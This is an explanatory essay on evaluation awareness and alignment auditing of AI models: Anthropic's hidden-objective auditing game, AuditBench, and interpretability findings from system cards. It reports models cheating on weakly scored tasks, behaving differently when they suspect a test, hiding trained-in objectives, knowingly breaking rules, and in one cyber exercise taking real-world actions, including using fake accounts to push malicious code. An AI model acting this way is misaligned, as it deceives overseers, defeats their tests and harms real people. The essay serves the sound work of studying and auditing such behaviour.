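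A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is therefore hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected a test less often, or it may just have written about its suspicion less often.

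Anthropic has tried to use models' internals to measure their awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an audit, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how clearly the internal readings connect this awareness to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% does not contradict AISI's 96%, because Anthropic used different tests and applied a stricter criterion, whether the awareness shaped a choice.

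### Suspicion can make behaviour better or worse

An experimenter can test whether suspicion of being evaluated changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a cue and keeping the rest of the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that offers an obvious way to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

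This result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a further check supports it. On tasks built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, so Fable 5.2 looked much more honest on those tasks. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an accidental weakness, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

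Other experiments found that models behaved worse in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models working on long tasks handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six handled them less well in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

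Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar conclusion about Gemini, according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*. When Gemini interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest, it took more unethical actions, apparently because it treated them as the solution. The essay also reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research had found the opposite effect in 2025, when reasoning about being evaluated made a model less likely to act covertly.

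One such misreading occurred in July 2026, when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one run in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

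In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence against a model even when its reasoning describes the setting as simulated. This seems right, since a model that is wrong about which settings are simulated can do real damage.

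AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about why. XenoSpectrum reports that one explanation is improved training and the other is that the newer models noticed they were being tested. Both explanations fit the test scores, but they predict different behaviour in use.

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by making tests that look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that takes real past conversations, with identifying details removed, and keeps their openings fixed while testing the new model. According to OpenAI's *Deployment simulation*, old conversations can also reveal new kinds of failure, whereas fixed tests usually cover kinds that someone has already thought of. But those conversations were with an earlier model, and people may ask a more capable one for different things. The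 sample also has to be very large to include rare failures.

### Testing the developer's understanding

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued for a different remedy, in which safety evaluations also test how well developers understand their models. One model may behave well because training gave it the aims its developer wanted, and another because good behaviour gets it through the tests. If their answers are the same, no behavioural test can distinguish them. A general theory of deep learning would not be enough, because it would not show what a particular network has learned.

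One objection is that nobody in 2023 had an agreed way to measure understanding. Another is that a convincing explanation may be wrong, as the surgeons' case for radical mastectomy was. A developer under commercial pressure would also have a strong incentive to produce a plausible story about its model.

A second objection is that no developer could fully explain a large model then, and none can now. A strict requirement would keep every such model off the market, including useful ones, the outcome LeCun warned about in 2017. Regulators could limit the requirement to models capable of serious harm, or ask only for enough understanding to rule out certain dangerous failures. Either change would weaken the objection, but someone would have to decide how much understanding is enough.

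An understanding of a model, like a theory, can also fail outside the range where people have checked it, so this kind of evaluation would supplement behavioural tests but could not replace them.

A practical answer to the first objection is to test understanding in a way that people can fail. One team deliberately trains a fault into a model, and a second team has to find it without being told what it is. Auditors show some real understanding of the model by finding the fault, and a persuasive report that gets it wrong doesn't count.

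### The model that liked chocolate in recipes

Anthropic ran a game of this kind with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The model's hidden objective concerned reward models, the programs that imitate human judgement to rate a chatbot's answers during training.

The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the model on documents claiming that reward models have these flaws, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. Only the documents' claims about reward models connected the 52 behaviours, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of getting high ratings. They also trained it not to admit to this objective.

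Four teams then investigated the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded.

Some auditors talked to the model and catalogued its many quirks. Others prompted it to rate its own character, which produced a score of 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Auditors also used *sparse autoencoders*, programs that break a network's internal values into many patterns, called features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The decisive step for all three successful teams was finding the small part of the training data that described the 52 flaws. After that, they could read the full list or prompt the model for it.

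The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. This is consistent with the data being crucial, but four teams is a small sample. If access to the data made no difference and exactly one team had to fail, there would still be a one in four chance of it being that team. The teams also had different levels of access to the model itself. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance.

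The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, and one researcher found the revealing data in 90 minutes. As a baseline, Anthropic then ran an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to the team's prompt, which mentioned an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours. This search found the same documents equally well, so the team may not have needed interpretability to find them.

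The autoencoder could do some things that the baseline could not. If an auditor has only a strange omelette recipe with chocolate in it, searching the training data for similar texts produces more recipes. The autoencoder showed that the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about flaws in reward models. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they were a cause of the model adding chocolate. This is good evidence about mechanism, but Anthropic concluded that its work did not yet show whether interpretability makes audits better in practice.

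### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

A game with human auditors is hard to repeat, because once people know a model's secret they can't search for it again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a program as the auditor, and 56 models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are obvious, such as flattering the user in every conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

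All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 documents that described the behaviour without demonstrating it.

The models often revealed their behaviours when questioned, so the team trained them further to stop this, using either a milder or a stronger method. The team had planted each behaviour by training on either documents or conversations, so there were four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in all. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method reduced the share of test prompts that drew an admission from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% for those trained on conversations.

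The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the target. In twelve of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool:

- Three black-box tools let it write the beginning of the target's answer, have the target write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside a chat.
- Three more did the same with the help of a second model, which generated many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results.
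- One supplied transcripts from Petri, an existing program that tests models in prepared scenarios.
- Five white-box tools examined the target's internal values or altered them.

After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator had to name ten candidate behaviours, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Every configuration had 16 attempts at each of the 56 targets, or 896 in total.

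| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing a given beginning, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without varied prompts | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering internal values to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

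The gaps at the top of this table are large, but differences of 2 or 3 points mean little because the 896 attempts cover only 14 separate behaviours. The attempts are therefore far from independent, like the questions in the reading test DROP, many of which share a passage.

The success rate depended as much on how the researchers had trained the target as on the tool. Across tools, it averaged 51.3% for models trained on documents with the milder suppression, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger suppression. On these hardest targets, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than plain conversation, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

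White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest group, where the five tools averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for plain conversation and 86.6% for the best black-box tool. On models trained on conversations with the milder suppression, white-box tools made almost no difference. On both groups with the stronger suppression, they scored between 3 and 4 points below plain conversation.

Unequal tuning may explain part of this pattern. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all from the two groups with milder suppression, and tools tuned on those models might do worse on the others. Tuning can't explain all of it, because the best black-box tool still reached 82.6% on the document-trained models with stronger suppression. But the white-box tools needed several stages of filtering before their output was usable, so they had more settings that could fit the development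 models too closely.

### When a good tool did not help

Interpretability did help in individual cases. One model was sceptical about proposals to regulate AI, but only when somebody discussed specific legislation. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. When it had a list of active features from a sparse autoencoder, several of which concerned AI governance and regulation, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16. With a model trained to describe internal activations in words, it succeeded in 14. However, the sceptical model was one of those used to develop the tools, and two black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

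No white-box tool revealed the hidden behaviour of the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the two models with milder suppression.

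Some tools produced useful evidence that did not lead to a correct answer. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. The first is that the investigator underused its tools. It never had the target continue plain text in two thirds of the attempts where it could have, which helps explain why the version that generated prompts automatically worked so much better.

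Some tools also distracted the investigator. Investigators that read Petri's transcripts asked the target about a third as many questions as those without them, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for plain conversation, but concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. Targets altered to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued.

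The third reason is that the investigator sometimes had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators took it for sycophancy. Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its programs. The autoencoder showed features about programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

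Similarly, in Bean's medical trial, chatbots often named a relevant condition, but the people talking to them did not choose it. In both cases, testing the tool alone would have overestimated how well someone would do with it. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might narrow that gap, but it would not necessarily change how the tools rank, since it might also get more out of plain conversation.

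### How much a clean audit should reassure anyone

Every target model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour to find. In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand whether there is one, and an investigator that must name ten behaviours will name ten even for a harmless model. AuditBench therefore measures how often an audit finds a real hidden behaviour, but not how often it raises a false alarm.

The success rate also determines how much a clean result is worth. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden fault, and that auditors never accuse a harmless one. If they find 58% of faults, the chance that a model with a clean audit is faulty is

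0.1 × 0.42/(0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

If audits find only 22% of faults, as on the hardest targets, a model that passes still has an 8% chance of having one, barely below the 10% before the audit. It is hard to know which success rate applies to a fault that arose on its own.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues added each behaviour to a finished model through brief, narrow training. They cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small and readable part of the network's internal patterns. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be spread more widely through the network.

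The best tool's success may also depend on how the team planted the behaviours. Having a model continue plain text worked best on targets trained on documents, which are the kind of text this method produces. The auditing game had a similar weakness because a small set of documents explained everything wrong with the model, and Anthropic warns that real faults may have no such explanation. A judge can also compare a guess with a planted behaviour's one-line description, but an undesirable tendency in a real model may be several loosely related habits.

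In other respects planted faults may be harder to find, because the researchers deliberately trained their models not to reveal them, and nobody does this to an ordinary product. The sycophancy of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a natural fault, and users noticed it within two days. It resembles the flattery in AuditBench, which the investigator reliably found through conversation alone. The most worrying faults appear rarely or only in special circumstances, and there is little evidence about how well planted examples represent natural faults of this kind. For this reason, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying tools on many kinds of target.

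### Interpretability in release decisions

AI companies already use these audits, although these questions are not settled. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Anthropic has gone further in using interpretability, for example in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable model to date. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card, describes a new requirement that the model undergo 24 hours of alignment testing before staff could use it in tools that let it act on its own. The team responsible included interpretability researchers.

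*Overview*, another part of the same summary, reports that the model did better than its predecessors on nearly every safety measure in about 2,300 behavioural test sessions. But in about 29% of the transcripts, it privately considered whether it was being tested. *Section 4a* adds that when the model broke rules, internal patterns associated with rule violation, concealment and manipulation were regularly active, even where its written reasoning contained no sign of them.

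A tester could see the rule-breaking without these methods, but interpretability added evidence about whether it was a mistake. A model that deletes a file because it misunderstood an instruction needs clearer instructions, though these are unlikely to help if the model internally represents the deletion as forbidden. Anthropic also reported evidence of knowing rule-breaking in Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressions.

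Labels such as "concealment" need caution, because researchers choose them after looking at when a pattern is active. A pattern might be active because the text is about concealment, without influencing what the model does. Experiments that change the pattern are more informative. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic found internal signs of unspoken test awareness and suppressed them. Deceptive behaviour then increased, by more than in other recent Claude models.

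This is the clearest example of researchers using interpretability to find something that the behavioural tests had missed. It suggests that the model looked somewhat more honest in the ordinary tests than it would have if it had not picked up signs that it was being tested. The size of the effect is less certain, because suppressing an internal pattern can disturb other parts of a model's reasoning. Suppressing an unrelated pattern of similar strength would show how much of the change comes from the disturbance alone.

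Later in the year, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations where testers gave models more freedom, not to interpretability findings. Before the change, the company's interpretability researchers had reported that models knowingly broke rules, and the system card for Mythos 5 had rated that model's behaviour ahead of nearly all earlier Claude models.

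For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic published how often test awareness shaped the model's choices but gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse it made them. Readers therefore can't tell from the 43% figure how far to adjust the behavioural results. Running the same scenarios with and without the suppression, and publishing both failure rates, would give at least a rough answer.
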